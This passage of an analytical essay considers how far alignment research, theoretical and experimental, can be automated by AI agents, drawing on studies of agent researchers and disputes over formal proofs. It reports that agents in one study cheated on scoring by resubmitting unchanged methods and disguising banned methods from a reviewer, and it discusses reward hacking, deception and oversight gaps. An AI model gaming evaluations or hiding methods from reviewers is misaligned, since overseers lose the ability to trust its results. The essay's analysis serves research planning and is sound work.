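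Writing a proof in Lean can also be a much larger job than finding it. OpenAI's earlier solution to another Erdős problem filled 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. Alignment theorists will probably face the same difficulty, since they often use their own definitions.

### Definitions and conjectures

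The criticism of Zarncke's map showed that a proof can pass Lean's checks without establishing what people meant it to. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a more prominent case. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not match the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

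A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is closer to the difficulties of alignment. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the official description of the prize problem expressly excludes the kind of existence OpenAI proved. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the physicists who assessed the proof mainly checked that the Lean code matched the claims stated in words. If the objection is right, the proof may be correct without solving the prize problem, and no proof checker could detect this.

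Alignment theorists face this risk with almost every important term. An AI system might prove that a certain agent never manipulates its operators, but the theorem would be worthless if the definition of manipulation left out flattery. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the tacit knowledge of the best human researchers.

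There is less evidence about conjectures. Several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed some of the questions in the October release, because these were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, it is harder to pose a question whose answer matters than one that can be answered.

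A correct proof may also be of little use if nobody can follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Readability matters less when a theorist needs only a yes or no. If a system settled ARC's no-coincidence conjecture with an unreadable Lean proof, ARC would have its answer but could not use the proof's ideas elsewhere until somebody understood them.

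### Experiments

The best results in automated alignment research come from problems that already have a way to score solutions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking in small open models. Five agents at a time worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and sharing the results. On all ten problems, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen.

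Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which there was one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost around $130, at about $4 an hour each, not counting computing for the experiments. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their performance.

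The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure, while the human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The result is good evidence that repeated testing and revision works when several benchmarks capture the problem. With only one benchmark, the agents' improvements did not generalise. If nobody has built a benchmark, because a failure is new or too rare to observe, the agents have no score to improve.

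Two other findings matter for automating less conventional research. The agents tended to follow the dominant literature; for example, 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. They also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and sometimes by disguising a banned method from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues caught these cases, but warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

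### Judging what matters

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that gave them no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished conference papers, one of them about controlling the personas of language models. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results.

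The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

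The agents' own automatic reviewer never accepted either paper in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed serious objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents lacked the judgement to act on the serious ones, so they added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but neither system is the latest, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones. In *Import AI 461*, Clark describes a broader benchmark of 82 tasks that should be easy for human researchers, such as recognising after five failed rounds that an approach is a dead end. The best system scored 68.3 per cent overall.

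### Whether theory is safer to automate

Resolution argues that theory makes automated research more trustworthy because it offers better ways to tell real progress from apparent progress. In its launch announcement, it claimed that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". In its funding announcement, it added that theorists have more sources of ground truth than people who only try to improve an empirical score. Resolution wants to screen each idea by both theory and experiment, since its theories will be too simplified to rely on proof alone.

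A calculation shows why a second filter would help. Suppose that agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 50 are true, and that an experiment passes 90 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones. It will pass 45 true claims and 95 false ones, so only 32 per cent of the claims that pass are true. If theory provides a second filter that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 40 true claims and 10 false ones remain, and the share rises to 81 per cent. But if the second filter makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 32 per cent.

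In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt, among other things, that independence holds. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a theorem or experiment implies about a future system's alignment is a fuzzy one. People's judgement on such fuzzy questions is often systematically wrong.

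They expect errors in automated research to be harder for people to notice than errors in human research. As in the camera story, training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. Agents can produce far more work than people can check carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

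The errors may also share a cause. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and are all wrong if it is false, that chance is at least 5 per cent. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences later work would eventually expose the mistake, but in alignment people might deploy a dangerous system before that happens.

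The two sides of this dispute overlap. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau helped write the paper by Bowkis and colleagues before they co-founded Resolution, and Resolution cites it as a reason why automation may fail even if the AI systems are not scheming. The evidence so far suggests that whether a task is crisp or fuzzy matters more than whether it is theory or experiment. Agents did well in Chen's experiments, which had clear scores, and badly in Kirgis's, which did not. Resolution's claim is therefore strongest for theory that people have already made precise, and weakest for the work of making theory precise.

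Bowkis and colleagues' objection also gives theorists problems to work on. Existing forms of debate include no method for combining uncertain conclusions that depend on each other. One proposal is for an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new results, which people could check more thoroughly. A second agent would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from those results alone, and its accuracy would provide a score.

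### What a group of three should hand over

The table applies these findings to problems from earlier sections. How it divides the problems is a judgement, since nobody has tested agents on most of these tasks.

| Problem | Work that agents could make cheap | Work that still depends on judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural latents | Tightening error bounds and looking for counterexamples | Whether concepts such as honesty meet the definition |
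| Singular learning theory | Estimating learning coefficients for many fine-tuned models | Whether the coefficient reveals anything about goals |
| Mechanistic estimation | Searching for algorithms that beat sampling | What counts as a catastrophe, and on which inputs |
| Shutdown | Proving what follows from given preferences | Whether the conditions rule out manipulation |
| Debate | Proving theorems about variants of the rules | How to describe the systematic errors of human judges |

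As agents make proofs faster to produce, checking them takes up more of the group's time. Three people have about 60 working days a month between them. If their agents produced 40 claimed proofs a month and each took two days to check, checking would take 80 days. If every proof came in Lean, they would only have to check the statements, which at half a day each would take 20 days. A problem that can be stated in Lean without much preparation is therefore more attractive than it used to be, although this gives the group another reason to prefer easy problems to important ones.

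The group must also decide whether to do a piece of work now or wait for better systems. Suppose it would take W weeks with today's systems, and that this time halves every h weeks. If the group waits s weeks and then uses whatever is available, it will finish after

s + W · 2^(−s/h)

weeks. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if W is more than h/ln 2, or about 1.44h. If h is 26 weeks, which is purely an assumption, the threshold is about 38 weeks. A 20-week proof should start now. A two-year series of proofs would be finished soonest if the group waited 38 weeks, and would then take 76 weeks in all instead of 104.

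But this assumes that the group is stuck with the systems it started with. If it can switch to better ones as they appear, the same series takes about 50 weeks from today, or 64 weeks if the group waits 38 weeks before starting. Waiting then delays the result by 14 weeks but saves about 24 weeks of the group's labour. That is worthwhile only if the group has something better to do in the meantime. It usually does, because the labour needed for the work in the right-hand column isn't falling as quickly. For example, it could test its definitions on hard cases, since it won't need the postponed proofs for any definition that fails.

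Even with automation, a group should immediately try to prove any lemma that could show within a few weeks that its whole approach is mistaken. Personal credit is a worse reason to hurry. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematician named van Doorn who thought in 2025 that he was still better than AI, and that he should finish his projects then if he wanted them to be his own. An alignment group mainly needs the answer, whoever finds it, but a researcher whose next grant depends on publications may feel the same pressure.

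Access to models is likely to limit a small group more than the price of using them. At the prices in these studies, three people could afford many attempts at lemmas and short experiments, though not experiments on large models. But OpenAI's October results came from a model that outsiders could not use. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians, under a programme for academic researchers. That would help a university group more than three independent theorists, and it comes with no promise of access to unreleased models. A small group should therefore plan around systems it can already use, and reconsider the proofs it has put off when it gets access to better ones.
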